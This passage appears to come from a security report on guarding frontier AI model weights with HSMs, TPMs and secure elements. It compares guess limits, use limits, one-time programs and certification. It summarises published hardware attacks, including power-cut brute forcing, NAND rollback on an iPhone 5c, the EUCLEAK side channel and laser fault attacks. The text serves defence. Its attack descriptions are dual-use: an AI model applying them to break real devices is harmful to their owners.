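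The design should remove two common targets for attack, the stored count and the instruction that compares it with the limit. The manufacturer claims that nobody can restore a slot, but that depends on the chip's physical protection, just as a counter does. An attacker who could write the old contents back into a slot would regain a guess.

Recovery services apply the same idea over a network. Users store a backup key with a provider and protect it with a PIN or password, and the provider's hardware limits the guesses. As of 2022, according to Eldridge and colleagues, Apple's Cloud Key Vault kept each user's entry inside an HSM and allowed up to ten attempts. Apple had set up the service so that even Apple could not access the keys. Google ran a similar service with its own security chips. The messaging service Signal also allowed ten attempts, but it used a TEE on an Intel processor, so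 its limit depended on the security of that environment.

These services resemble a company's key hardware more closely than a phone does, because they run in data centres and answer remote requests. Unlike a phone, they need several copies of each entry in case an HSM fails. If five HSMs hold copies and each keeps its own count, an attacker gets 50 guesses instead of ten. The HSMs therefore have to agree on a single count before any of them checks a guess, even when some are out of contact. A company that installs spare HSMs for its wrapping key has the same problem.

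### How attackers got extra guesses

The attack that cuts the power has worked on real phones. Schneier (2015), in *Brute-Forcing iPhone PINs*, discussed a box that connected to an iPhone by cable and tried one PIN after another. The attacker needed the phone itself and apparently had to open it to bypass the battery. The box detected each failed guess and cut the power before the phone had saved the failure. Ten tries would have given an attacker a 0.1% chance of finding a random four-digit PIN, but the box was certain to find it within about five days. Several of Schneier's readers pointed out that the phone should have counted the attempt before checking it.

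TPMs have had a related weakness. A vulnerability entry published by Intruder, a security company, says that under several revisions of the TPM 2.0 specification, from 1.38 to 1.59, a TPM that didn't shut down properly might handle its failure record incorrectly. This could let an attacker guess more often than intended. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 6 out of 10. Because the mistake was in the specification, a manufacturer could follow it and still build a TPM with a weak limit.

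An attacker who can restore an old value of the count can still get around the limit, even if the device saves each new count in time. *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) demonstrated this on an iPhone 5c. The phone mixed the passcode with a secret number inside its processor, so nobody could guess the passcode on another computer. But it kept its record of failed attempts in an ordinary flash chip outside the processor, and the processor could not detect when the chip's contents had been replaced with an older copy.

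Skorobogatov needed physical possession of the phone, the skill to detach its memory chip without damage, and parts that cost less than $100. Each time he restored the memory to its earlier state, he got six more guesses before the phone imposed a one-minute delay. A full round took about 90 seconds. Trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take 1,667 rounds, or about 40 hours by his estimate.

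A six-digit passcode would have required more than 160,000 restorations. Flash memory wears out after a few thousand rewrites, so the original chip would probably have failed before he found the passcode. He then made working copies of the chip, which solved this problem and halved the time per round to 45 seconds. He estimated that at that speed the attack would take at most 20 hours for a four-digit passcode and about three months for a six-digit one. His prototype still required someone to swap chips by hand, and he expected automation to make it faster.

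A few months before Skorobogatov's experiment, the FBI wanted to open an iPhone 5c that had belonged to a suspect in the December 2015 shootings in San Bernardino, California. The FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters that restoring the memory in this way did not work. The experiment showed that it could. A company should therefore be careful when a supplier says that an attack on its hardware is infeasible, particularly if nobody outside the supplier has tried it.

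The same case showed that an attacker can also get around a limit by replacing the software that enforces it. Fortune (2016) reported that a court ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system without the delays and the automatic erasure. Apple objected, and according to Skorobogatov, the Justice Department dropped its demand after getting into the phone by other means. The order made sense only because software enforced the limit and the phone would accept new software from Apple. Anyone who stole Apple's signing key could have removed the limit without Apple's help. If an HSM enforces its guess limit in updatable firmware, the key that signs the firmware needs at least as much protection as the keys inside the HSM.

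Restoring old data is often easier on a server than on a phone. If a company writes its own key service and records wrong PINs in an ordinary database, an administrator who restores last night's backup also restores last night's count. He doesn't need to tamper with any hardware, and he might not realise he has reset the count. Some HSMs store encrypted records on the host computer's disk, as Smith and Weingart's card could. Encryption doesn't show whether a record is the latest version, so the HSM has to keep the count, or data that lets it detect an old count, in its own protected memory.

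### Countermeasures and what they leave exposed

Skorobogatov recommended stronger authentication between the processor and its memory, and checks to reject replayed data. Apple's later hardware takes a similar approach. He also advised users to choose passcodes of at least six digits or, better, eight characters. He tested the iPhone 5c, which had no Secure Enclave, and did not test newer models.

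Apple has built a Secure Enclave into every iPhone from the 5s onwards, but the early versions kept their records in a simple memory chip.

According to Apple, that chip had no security features of its own, and only its wiring kept other components from reading it. In devices with the A12 processor or later, Apple replaced it with a dedicated storage chip that detects physical tampering and communicates with the Secure Enclave over an encrypted, authenticated connection. Devices first released in autumn 2020 or later have a second version, which added the counter lockboxes. The count is now stored inside a chip that accepts unlock attempts only from its own Secure Enclave, so an attacker can no longer change it by copying the phone's main flash memory and restoring the copy.

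Apple uses a different method for the Secure Enclave's working memory, which is too large to fit inside the protected area. From the A11 processor onwards, the Secure Enclave stores a number with each block of memory and changes that number whenever it writes to the block. It combines these numbers into a tree of check values and keeps the top value inside the chip. If someone replaces a block with an older copy, the copy won't match the tree, and the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the device restarts. An HSM could use the same method to detect old records on a host computer's disk.

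Apple has also made it harder to remove the guess limit by changing the software. From the A10 processor onwards, the Secure Enclave can derive keys partly from a fingerprint of its own operating system. Altered software has a different fingerprint, so it produces different keys that don't open the user's data. Apple says this helps when someone makes critical changes without the user's authorisation. It does less against a harmful update that the owner approves, so a company still has to control who can approve firmware for its HSMs.

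None of this makes the PIN stronger. Apple deliberately slows each passcode check to about 80 milliseconds. If an attacker found a new way around the count but still had to use the device for each guess, he could try every four-digit passcode in about 13 minutes and every six-digit one in about 22 hours. A random passcode of six lowercase letters and digits could take him up to five and a half years to guess. If he also extracted the secret number from the processor, he could guess on faster computers and might find even that passcode quickly.

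A long random PIN is therefore worthwhile even on a device with a strict limit, because it still offers some protection if the limit fails. Attacks by outsiders, such as Skorobogatov's on a phone, show how a device actually behaves, so they are stronger evidence than Apple's and Tropic Square's descriptions of how their chips should work. Eldridge and colleagues assume in their model that nobody can break into the hardware, so their work doesn't test whether anyone can.

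### Delay, lockout or erasure

After too many wrong guesses, a device can make the user wait, lock until someone with authority reopens it, or erase the key. Erasure is the strictest protection against theft, but it is also the most useful to a saboteur, who can destroy the key by deliberately guessing wrong.

If a device uses a delay, allowing *q*<sub>0</sub> guesses at once and one more after each interval *d*, an attacker who has time *T* gets about *q*<sub>0</sub> + *T*/*d* guesses. The table gives the attacker's chance of success after a year.

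| Rule | Guesses in a year | Random 6-digit PIN | Random 10-digit PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase after 10 tries | 10 | 0.001% | 0.0000001% |
| 10 tries, then one every 8 hours | 1,105 | 0.11% | 0.000011% |
| 32 tries, then one every 2 hours | 4,412 | 0.44% | 0.000044% |
| 32 tries, then one every 10 minutes | 52,592 | 5.3% | 0.00053% |

With a six-digit PIN, a ten-minute delay between guesses is too weak for an asset as valuable as frontier weights, since a program could make all 52,592 guesses that the delay allows in a year. With a ten-digit PIN and the same delay, an attacker guessing for a year is less likely to succeed than one with ten tries at a six-digit PIN. Adding four digits can therefore replace erasing the key after ten wrong guesses, and it prevents anyone from destroying the key by entering wrong PINs. This assumes that the PIN is random and that the attacker can't bypass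 the delay. A thief who has stolen the device can also keep guessing for longer than a year, although the model may be out of date by then.

Even people with little to lose worry about erasure. Gruber, a technology writer, vaguely feared that a friend in a bar might wipe his iPhone as a prank by entering ten wrong passcodes. He asked his Twitter followers whether they had turned on the setting that erases an iPhone after ten failures, and two-thirds of the more than 4,000 who replied said they had not. The poll was informal, but many owners apparently leave the setting off, so it protects fewer phones than its designers might hope.

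Apple reduces the risk of a prankster erasing someone's phone by adding delays between wrong guesses. Under its current schedule, the delays between the fourth and tenth wrong entries add up to 12 hours and 21 minutes, so the prankster would have to keep the phone overnight. ElcomSoft's *The Evolution of iOS Passcode Security* reports tests on iPhones running iOS 10 to 12 in which the delays added up to only about two and a half hours before the phone erased its data or disabled itself. Apple also doesn't count repeats of the same wrong passcode, which don't help an attacker. Restarting the phone doesn't shorten a delay, because the timer starts again.

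Twelve hours of delays would not stop a determined saboteur, because an intruder with remote access to an HSM over a weekend can wait them out, and so can a malicious program. Apple relaxed the limits on the Mac because of this danger. After the user logs in, a Mac stops enforcing them until the next restart, so that malware can't destroy the user's data by entering wrong passwords. A program on an unlocked Mac may already be able to read many of the user's files, so Apple gives up relatively little security by letting it guess.

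Temporary lockouts can also cause damage. A TPM keeps one count for all its keys, so a single faulty or hostile program can block every password-protected key on the computer. After 32 failures, the program needs only one more wrong entry every ten minutes to keep the TPM locked. Microsoft's *TPM Group Policy settings* describes a partial defence in Windows, which counts each standard user's failures within a set period. According to the policy text reproduced in Kapil Arya's *Standard User Lockout Duration*, a user who reaches the threshold can't send further commands that require authorisation. The TPM stays available to everyone else. This defence doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account.

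The principle also works for a company's HSMs. The company can require requesters to prove their identity before entering a PIN, and count each requester's failures separately. It can accept PINs only from a keypad on the device or from a few machines on an isolated network. It should also treat wrong entries as a warning. After five failures on an HSM that guards frontier weights, it can phone the administrator to find out whether they were mistakes or an attack.

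A secret that triggers erasure needs the same care as one that unlocks the key. TROPIC01 offers a "wiping PIN", which looks like a normal PIN, but entering it destroys the protected data. It could help an employee forced by criminals to unlock a device. But an insider who learns it can destroy the key with one entry, without waiting out any delays.

The harm from erasing a key depends on whether the key can be replaced. If an administrator's smart card erases itself, a colleague can issue a new one the same day. But when an HSM erases the only copy of a wrapping key, the company loses every encrypted copy of the weights that depends on it, perhaps after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Losing a signing key could be even worse if chips already in use accept only updates signed with that key.

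A company should let cards and other replaceable credentials erase their keys after too many wrong guesses, and a limit of three to ten tries is enough for them. For an HSM that holds a wrapping key or signing key, it is safer to use a long random PIN with delays after wrong guesses, then a lockout that only several people together can lift. If the company does want the HSM to erase its keys, it first needs a backup that the same attacker can't reach and that doesn't allow a fresh set of guesses.

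## Limiting how many times a key can be used

A guess limit doesn't stop a dishonest administrator who knows the PIN, but a limit on how many times the key can be used applies to him too. Engineers have proposed enforcing use limits with parts that physically wear out, programs that can run only once, and counters inside key hardware. A use limit protects less when an attacker gains more from a single use, which is a serious problem for model weights.

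### Hardware that wears out

*Lemonade from Lemons* (Deng, Feldman and colleagues, 2017) proposes using hardware wear, which chip designers normally try to prevent, as a security feature. The design uses nanoelectromechanical (NEMS) switches, microscopic switches with a moving part that opens and closes an electrical contact. Each switch breaks after some number of uses. If a device can reach its key only through these switches, every login wears them a little, until eventually the device can no longer reach the key.

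Their example is a phone whose owner logs in at most 50 times a day for five years. He needs

50 × 365 × 5 = 91,250 uses,

so the phone gets hardware that wears out after about that many. Wrong passwords wear the switches as much as right ones, which means that a thief who steals the phone on its first day has about 91,250 guesses. Deng and colleagues assume passwords of at least eight characters and conclude that his chance of success is negligible, even if he guesses as well as professional password crackers do.

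That conclusion depends heavily on the passwords. A thief with 91,250 guesses has about a 1 in 31 million chance of finding a randomly generated password of eight lowercase letters and digits, but a 9% chance of finding a random six-digit PIN. Passwords that people choose themselves are also a problem, because the thief has enough guesses to try tens of thousands of common ones. The phone would have to reject popular passwords for the chance to be negligible.

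The switches limit only the total number of logins and cannot enforce the figure of 50 a day, so a thief can use the remaining attempts as fast as the phone accepts guesses. If he steals the phone after four years of 50 logins a day, he has only about 18,250 guesses. For people who log in more often, Deng and colleagues propose installing several copies of the hardware and periodically re-encrypting the phone's storage. With ten copies, the owner could log in 500 times a day.

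Skorobogatov got extra guesses on an iPhone by restoring an old copy of its memory, which reset the stored count of guesses. Wear has a clear advantage here because restoring memory does not repair a worn contact.

### Guaranteeing a minimum and a maximum

The owner loses access to the key if the switches break too early, and an attacker gets extra guesses if they last too long. Deng's *A Statistical View of Architecture Design* therefore aims to guarantee both a minimum and a maximum number of uses with high probability, even though individual switches vary widely.

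Suppose a designer wants a part that works at least 100 and at most 120 times. He has switches that each have a 10% chance of failing before 100 uses and a 10% chance of still working after 120. The table shows the result of combining 21 of them, assuming they fail independently. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Fails before 100 uses | Still works after 120 uses |
|---|---|---|
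| One switch | 10% | 10% |
| 21 switches, any one is enough | Almost never | 89% |
| 21 switches, all are needed | 89% | Almost never |
| 21 switches, any 11 are enough | 0.00014% | 0.00014% |

Parallel switches alone protect the owner from early lockout but let an attacker keep guessing for too long. Requiring every switch to work stops the attacker sooner but can lock the owner out early. If the part instead requires an intermediate number of working switches, it fails early only if 11 or more switches fail early, which is very unlikely, and it lasts too long only if 11 or more switches do.

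Shamir's secret sharing can provide such a threshold. The designer picks a random polynomial of degree at most ten whose value at zero is the key (using arithmetic in a finite number system) and puts one point from it behind each of the 21 switches. Any 11 points determine the polynomial, so the device can reconstruct the key while at least 11 switches work. Once only ten work, the points behind them reveal nothing about the key. Reed–Solomon codes use similar mathematics to repair damaged data, but without added randomness they do not hide the data from someone who has too few pieces to reconstruct it.

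Deng and colleagues combined these methods with parallel structures, decision trees and copies of whole modules. Redundant encoding made the largest reported difference. With it, the number of switches needed grows linearly, rather than exponentially, with the variation between switches. For a limited-use connection, the total fell from 4 billion switches to about 0.8 million, or roughly nine for each of 91,250 logins.

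The researchers also considered how much chip area, energy and time the designs would need. Redundancy takes up area, and a login takes more energy and time if the device must operate several switches and then reconstruct the key. The results come from a design-space exploration, in which the researchers calculated how a range of candidate designs would perform given assumed switch lifetimes, and not from measurements of a finished chip.

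The calculation in the table would not hold for a real chip if switches from one production batch all last unusually long, or if an attacker finds operating conditions that slow the wear. Tiny switches can also fail by sticking permanently closed. They would then keep conducting, leaving the key accessible when the path to it should have broken.

Some of the interest in NEMS has moved to other uses. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) presents device fingerprints, derived from tiny manufacturing differences, as one of the most promising applications. A fingerprint can show which chip a server is communicating with, but it does not limit how many times the chip can use its key.

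### Programs that run once

A one-time program applies the limit to a whole computation instead of a stored key. The recipient can run it only once, on an input of their choice, and learns nothing about the program except the output and perhaps its approximate size. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed the idea in 2008. *One-Time Programs* (Green, 2022) illustrates it with a program that contains a secret document and releases it only for the correct four-digit PIN. Someone who intercepts the program gets one guess, so even this weak PIN gives reasonable protection.

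Software alone cannot do this. The recipient could save his computer's state before running the program, restore it afterwards and run the program again. This is the same rollback problem that affects stored guess counts. The 2008 design therefore adds a small piece of hardware and works as follows:

1. The author converts the program into a circuit of logic gates. For every wire in the circuit, she picks two random labels, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1.
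2. She encrypts each gate so that someone with one label for each incoming wire can compute exactly one label for the outgoing wire. Cryptographers call the result a garbled circuit.
3. She stores the two labels for each input wire in a one-time memory, a simple part that hands over one of two stored strings and erases the other.
4. The recipient asks for the labels that match his input and runs the circuit. He cannot run it on a second input because the hardware has erased the labels he would need.

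As of 2022, Green knew of nobody who had built the necessary hardware. *Unclonable Polymers and Their Cryptographic Applications* proposes a self-destructing polymer that would allow a slightly weaker form of one-time program, and a vault that erases its data after too many failed attempts. NIST (2014), the US standards institute, reported on a design for one-time memories made from isolated quantum bits. Its inventor, Yi-Kai Liu, called the design "still basic research".

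Eldridge and colleagues instead looked for a way to use hardware people already own. They replaced each one-time memory with counter lockboxes, the password-protected stores that erase a key after too many wrong guesses. In the simplest version, the author takes two lockboxes that each allow one try. She stores the label for 0 under the password "0" and the label for 1 under the password "1", then shuffles the lockboxes. An honest recipient who wants the label for 0 tries "0" on both, which opens one lockbox and causes the other to erase its contents.

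A cheater could try "0" on one lockbox and, if it opens, try "1" on the other. He gets both labels half the time. To stop him, the author splits each label into ℓ pieces, all of which are needed, and uses ℓ lockboxes for each label. The cheater now has to guess the password of every lockbox correctly, and his chance of doing so is

(ℓ! × ℓ!) / (2ℓ)!.

This probability is 1/2 with one lockbox per label and about 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> with 40 per label. But using 40 per label takes 80 lockboxes for each bit of input, or 20,480 for a 256-bit input.

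Eldridge and colleagues reduced the number of lockboxes by letting a cheater succeed on a few bits. They first encode the input with an error-correcting code, so that any two valid inputs differ in many positions. A cheater who obtains both labels in only a few positions still can't assemble a second valid input. They adapted the garbled circuit to stay secure despite these leaks. To keep a cheater's chance of success below about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, a 192-bit input needs 7,224 lockboxes and a 256-bit input needs 10,528.

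Many real lockboxes allow ten tries instead of one. The author can use up nine of them before handing over the lockbox, or she can choose its password at random from ten strings that all end in the right bit. An honest recipient tries all ten strings for his bit, while a cheater has 20 possibilities but still only ten tries.

A single run is expensive. A 256-bit input would need 10,528 lockboxes. An iPad that cost about $300 in 2022 appeared to hold up to 1,024, so the run would take 11 iPads, or about $3,300 of hardware. Apple reserves these lockboxes for its own operating system, so using them would also require removing Apple's software restrictions. Online recovery services offer lockboxes too, but Apple and Google provide only one per account. Signal requires a phone number for each, and numbers cost about $0.50 a month in bulk, so 10,528 of them would cost more than $5,000 a month.

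A 256-bit input can hold a file's digest, so in principle a company could give a contractor a one-time program that signs one release. Everyone would still have to trust that nobody can open the lockboxes or restore their counters. The company would also have to control whoever creates the programs, because that person can create a second one as easily as the first. Green suggests sending several copies in case the recipient mistypes his password.

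Eldridge and colleagues concede that someone who trusts a TEE can more easily put the whole limited program inside it. Similarly, an AI company that already trusts its own HSMs can have one count signatures, so it has little reason to buy thousands of lockboxes.

### Counters and the people who can reset them

A hardware counter is the most practical way to limit uses. The HSM stores the number of operations left for each key and, as with a guess limit, lowers the count before performing each operation. If the power fails between those two steps, the company loses a use, so the limit should include a small reserve.

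A company with several HSMs can divide the budget between them. If five HSMs share 100 uses, each gets 20, and the total stays at 100 even when they cannot communicate. But if an HSM breaks with 15 uses left, those 15 are lost.

Amazon's patent *Hardware secret usage limits* describes a device that holds a secret which software can't export. The device can perform only a certain number of operations with the secret, or only a certain number in a given period. Once it reaches the limit, it stops using the secret, temporarily or permanently. The patent distinguishes this limit from the one set by the processor's clock speed, so a device that is merely slow does not qualify.

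The most useful part of the patent is its requirement that the device cannot exceed or reset the limit "unilaterally", so someone who takes over the device's software gains no extra uses. But the main claims do not specify who else may reset the limit. If a single administrator can do it, the limit does not restrain that administrator. Requiring approval from three people in different departments would mean that a dishonest one needs two accomplices. The patent is evidence that Amazon had the idea, but not that the company has built or deployed such a device.

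| Method | What enforces the cap | Who can raise it | What happens at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearout switches | Physical wear | Nobody, for that part; someone with another copy of the key can install a new part | The path to the key breaks permanently |
| One-time program | Lockboxes that erase labels | Its author, by issuing another program | The program cannot run again |
| Counter in an HSM | Firmware and protected memory | Anyone allowed to reset the count or change the firmware | The HSM refuses requests or erases the key, depending on its design |
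| Amazon's patented limit | The device | Not the device alone; the main claims name no one else | The device stops temporarily or permanently |

A device that merely refuses requests once its count of remaining uses reaches zero still contains the key, so a later reset or a physical attack could make the key usable again. Erasing the key protects it better from theft, but outsiders may find the erasure hard to confirm. Researchers at UMass Amherst described a chip that stores a key in memristors, components whose electrical resistance can store data. The same memristors hold a fingerprint that can be read only after the key is erased. A company could use this fingerprint to check that a contractor's device had destroyed its key, but not whether someone had copied the key beforehand.

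Use limits also let an intruder sabotage a company by using up its key. An intruder who sends ten authorised requests a second would exhaust a budget of 91,250 in about two and a half hours. A rate limit of 50 a day would stretch that to five years and give the company time to notice. Wearout hardware is especially risky because nobody can restore the lost uses, so a company should not put its only copy of a wrapping key behind it.

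### One decryption can be enough

A use limit caps the number of forgeries, because each forgery requires another signature. It does not protect weights from an intruder who has copied the encrypted files, because one authorised request gets him the data key and he can then decrypt his copy without the HSM. The LLMjacking described earlier is closer to the signature case, since the attacker needs the owner's service for every answer he sells.

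Splitting the weights into 1,000 pieces with separate data keys does not by itself let a usage limit prevent theft. An intruder would need 1,000 operations to steal the whole model, but a legitimate server would need just as many to load it, so any budget large enough for one load is large enough for one theft. Splitting does help if each server loads only some of the pieces and the HSM refuses to give it keys for the rest, though the protection then comes from the permissions rather than the usage limit.

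The company could also re-encrypt the weights under a new data key after every release. This would stop an intruder who gets a data key today and copies the files next week, but not one who had already copied the files. Re-encrypting terabytes each time is a lot of work for such limited protection.

In theory, a one-time program avoids the problem because it releases an answer and never a reusable key. If a company could turn a whole model into one-time programs, each answer would use up a program and the weights would stay hidden, but the programs would be too large to be practical. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, generating a token takes one multiplication per parameter, and each multiplication needs only 64 encrypted gates of 32 bytes. The garbled circuit for a single token would take up about 200 terabytes, and the company would need a new one for each token.

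Use limits on decryption still have some value. A low limit forces the company to load the model less often, and each load could expose the weights by accident, for example if a server writes the data key to a log file. If each load has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the key, the chance of at least one leak is 63% over 1,000 loads and 1% over ten. The count can also reveal a theft, for example if the HSM shows four uses and the company knows of only three, although by then the thief has the key.

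The limit is most useful when the company has used up every permitted use before an attacker gains access to the HSM. Suppose the company sends encrypted weights to another data centre under a wrapping key that allows one decryption, and the receiving server uses it. Someone who copied the shipment and later gains access to the HSM cannot decrypt the weights, provided that the HSM has erased the wrapping key and the server has kept the data key secret. If the thief makes his request before the server does, he gets the weights, and the server's failed request alerts the company only after the theft.

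Limiting a key's uses works for a single shipment or a model the company has retired, but not for a model in daily use. Servers restart and new ones join, so the company has to keep enough uses available for them, and an intruder with the right permissions can take one of those uses.

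## Choosing, testing and backing up the key hardware

Guess limits and use limits protect a key only if the device enforces them correctly. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers broke several kinds of certified key hardware, and one attack gave them unlimited guesses at a password. A company should check how a device has held up against attacks as well as its specifications, and test the limits before relying on them. The backup needs the same care, because a thief will choose whichever copy of the key is easier to open.

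### Comparing HSMs, TPMs and secure elements

A network HSM is an appliance that servers reach over the company's own network. A cloud HSM does the same job, but the company rents it in a provider's data centre. TPMs and secure elements are single chips inside a larger machine.

| | Network HSM | Cloud HSM | TPM | Secure element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Tamper sensors, in a room the company controls | Similar hardware, in a building the provider controls | A small chip on the server's circuit board | Strong for its size, but often easy to steal |
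| Custom programs | On some models | Depends on the provider | No | Small ones, on some products |
| Speed | High | High | Low | Low |
| Key export | The owner can forbid it or allow only encrypted backups | The same, within the provider's settings | The owner can tie a key to one chip | Usually impossible |
| Guess limit | Varies by model and type of credential | Varies, and the cloud account has its own login | Built in | Common |

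Speed hardly matters for weights, though makers advertise it. Byrne reports in *Marvell Ups LiquidSecurity ECC Speed* that the chip maker Marvell's second HSM card handled 20% more RSA operations than its 2015 predecessor and ten times as many elliptic-curve operations (RSA and elliptic curves are the two main families of public-key cryptography). A company with 10,000 servers that each load a model once a day needs only one decryption about every nine seconds. If all 10,000 restart after a power failure and must be running again in ten minutes, it needs about 17 per second.

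Even a smart card comes close to that. In *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), each recording of a complete elliptic-curve signature on one card lasted 120 milliseconds, so the card could make about eight per second. If decryption takes about as long, one card could serve all 10,000 servers in about 20 minutes. A company that signs millions of small files needs a faster device.

Control over the hardware is a better basis for choosing. The owner of a network HSM can buy a second unit, cut its power during a PIN check and see whether it counts the attempt. A cloud customer normally can't do this and has to trust the provider and the certificate. A network HSM is therefore the safer choice for a wrapping key that guards frontier weights, provided the company can staff a secure room. Secure elements suit the administrators' smart cards, and a TPM suits a single server's identity.

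### What FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria test

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which include HSMs. According to NIST, it has four levels and covers areas such as authentication, firmware, physical security and self-tests. A published list sets out the tests that a laboratory runs on the device and the evidence that the maker must supply. The table simplifies a comparison of the levels by atsec (2019), a company that runs such a laboratory.

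| Level | Physical protection | Who can operate the module |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components | No login required |
| 2 | An opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | Anyone who logs in to an authorised role |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with sensors that respond when someone opens a cover or door | Named individuals who log in |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole module, and protection against fault injection | Named individuals who log in with more than one factor |

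Fault injection means disturbing a chip, for example with a laser or a voltage spike, so that it makes a mistake an attacker can use. Only Level 4 requires protection against it, so a Level 3 certificate is not evidence that an HSM can withstand a laser attack.

Many secure elements go through Common Criteria instead. The maker states which attacks its product should resist, and an accredited laboratory tries to break it. Buyers usually see an overall grade such as EAL6+. Roche explains that this grade combines several scores, including one from 1 to 5 for how strong an attacker the laboratory simulated. Buyers should check that score and the maker's claims, because a high grade for a narrow claim may not cover the feature they need.

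A certificate applies to specific versions of a product. Thales TCT, which sells HSMs to the US government, announced in August 2026 that version 7.15.1 for its Luna T7 had passed FIPS 140-3. If the maker later fixes a flaw, customers who install the fix may be running a version that isn't certified yet. For frontier weights, a known flaw is usually worse than a missing certificate, but a government contract may require the company to use a certified version.

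NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use modules certified under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, in new systems. A company that buys an HSM now should therefore ask for a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

Certification doesn't guarantee a strict guess limit either. FIPS 140-2 limited only the rate of guessing, requiring that an attacker's chance of guessing a credential stay below 1 in 100,000 in any one minute. A device that only just met this requirement would let an attacker try every possible PIN in about 100,000 minutes, or ten weeks. The buyer therefore has to ask how many wrong tries the device allows in total.

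### EUCLEAK and what 80 evaluations missed

Roche's EUCLEAK attack, published in September 2024, extracts signing keys from security chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. It is a side-channel attack, in which the attacker works out a secret by measuring physical effects of a computation, such as timing or electromagnetic radiation.

The chips use a common signature method called ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a new secret number *k* and combines it with the private key *d* and the file's digest *h*. It publishes two numbers, *r* and *s*, where *r* depends only on *k* and

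*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*.

*N* is a public constant. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

*d* = *r*<sup>−1</sup>(*ks* − *h*) mod *N*.

Infineon's software took slightly different amounts of time to compute *k*<sup>−1</sup> for different values of *k*, and the differences were visible in the chip's electromagnetic radiation. Roche used them to recover *k*.

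An attacker needs physical access to the chip for a few minutes, with the device's casing open. Roche estimated that the equipment costs about €10,000, including a computer. For some measurements he used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but he was confident a cheaper one would have been enough. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours, and he expected more engineering could cut it to under an hour. Finding the flaw and developing the attack took him two years, although someone repeating it can start from his paper.

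Roche extracted a key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites, and found the same flaw in newer Infineon chips, including a TPM. NinjaLab, his company, lists every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than 5.7 as affected. GCVE's vulnerability entry *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also lists the YubiHSM 2, a miniature HSM, with firmware older than 2.4.0.

EUCLEAK gets around use limits as well as guess limits. An employee allowed to sign with a vulnerable HSM already knows the PIN. If he can also open the device and measure it while it makes a few signatures, he can extract the key and then sign as often as he likes on his own computer.

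The flaw survived for 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest attack scores. These evaluations find flaws and make attacks harder, but a laboratory has limited time, and a clean result means only that its staff did not find a way in. Infineon has since written a fix, but side-channel flaws still turn up. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-6923* describes one in a TPM that could reveal a different kind of elliptic-curve key. Exploiting it requires physical access and high privileges, and its severity rating is only 3.8 out of 10.

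### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

Tangem makes cryptocurrency wallets that look like bank cards. After six wrong passwords, a card makes the user wait up to 45 seconds between attempts. Ledger's *The Vulnerability Exposing Tangem Cards to Brute-Force Attacks* (2025) describes how its researchers avoided the delay by cutting the card's power before it recorded a failure. They could tell from the card's electromagnetic radiation whether the password was right. With less than $5,000 of equipment, they could test about 2.5 passwords a second, so a four-digit PIN would take about an hour and a six-digit one less than five days.

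The flaw was in an encrypted communication feature that Tangem's own app never switched on. The researchers first attacked the card's ordinary password check and failed, so a buyer who tested only that check would have approved the card. Tangem replied in *Rumor vs. Reality* that the attack was impractical and would destroy the chip before it succeeded.

In 2026 the same researchers, from Ledger's security team, Donjon, reset a Tangem card's password with a laser. Their *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* explains that the card normally accepts a new password without the old one only in recovery mode. A laser pulse disrupted the check for that mode, so the card accepted any password they chose.

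The attack required the card, a laboratory costing about $250,000, and long preparation. After that preparation, it worked on every card tested and took about two hours per card. It worked even when the owner had switched off password recovery, because the firmware still contained the check. Owners can't install a fix because Tangem cards don't accept firmware updates.

The card uses a Samsung chip with an EAL6+ certificate, but the weak check was in Tangem's own firmware. The certificate covers the chip and its built-in defences, not the code a wallet maker adds (The Hacker News, 2026). A company that writes custom programs for its HSM takes the same risk.

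Tangem noted that Ledger is a competitor and that a thief can't tell whether a stolen card holds $50 or $50 million. The second point is reasonable for ordinary owners, but it doesn't help an AI company, whose attackers may know which HSM guards the weights. The laboratory would also cost only 2.5% of the $10 million that RAND assigns to an OC4 operation.

Donjon's attack on TROPIC01, the secure element that uses up a memory slot for each PIN guess, is more troubling for guess limits. According to Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026), the researchers used a laser to run their own firmware on the chip. At first they concluded that the guess-limiting mechanism was still safe because it was built into the hardware. Tropic Square's engineers then found a way past the hardware protection, and Donjon found one too after hearing that one existed.

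Buyers of the current chip can no longer rely on its guess limit against a well-equipped thief. An attacker needs full possession of the device, expert knowledge and equipment costing more than €30,000. The maker has published measures that strengthen current chips and plans to deliver redesigned ones in late 2026. To its credit, it also reported a flaw worse than the one the outside researchers had found.

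Entrust's nShield, a family of network HSMs, is the nearest example to an AI company's own equipment. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59703* (2025) says someone with physical access could open several nShield models without leaving any sign of tampering. Tenable's *CVE-2025-59696* says an attacker could alter or erase the appliance's record of tampering, a flaw Entrust fixed in later versions. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) stresses that the testers did not reach the HSM card inside the appliance or its keys.

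The attack undermined the usual way of checking whether someone has opened the box, though Entrust says it didn't expose any keys by itself. Smith and Weingart had warned in 1999 that an attacker could open, modify and reassemble a device so well that even trained analysts would not notice. Their own card therefore didn't rely on visible signs alone, and in November 1998 it earned the first Level 4 certificate under the original FIPS 140 standard.

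### Putting a key into service

Setting up an HSM involves a series of small steps, and a mistake in one of them can leave a copy of the key somewhere else. Entrust's *nShield Security World v13.9.6 Security Manual* (2026) covers trusted delivery, inspection, administrator cards, firmware versions and key backup, and tells customers to write their own operating procedures. A procedure for a wrapping key or signing key could run as follows:

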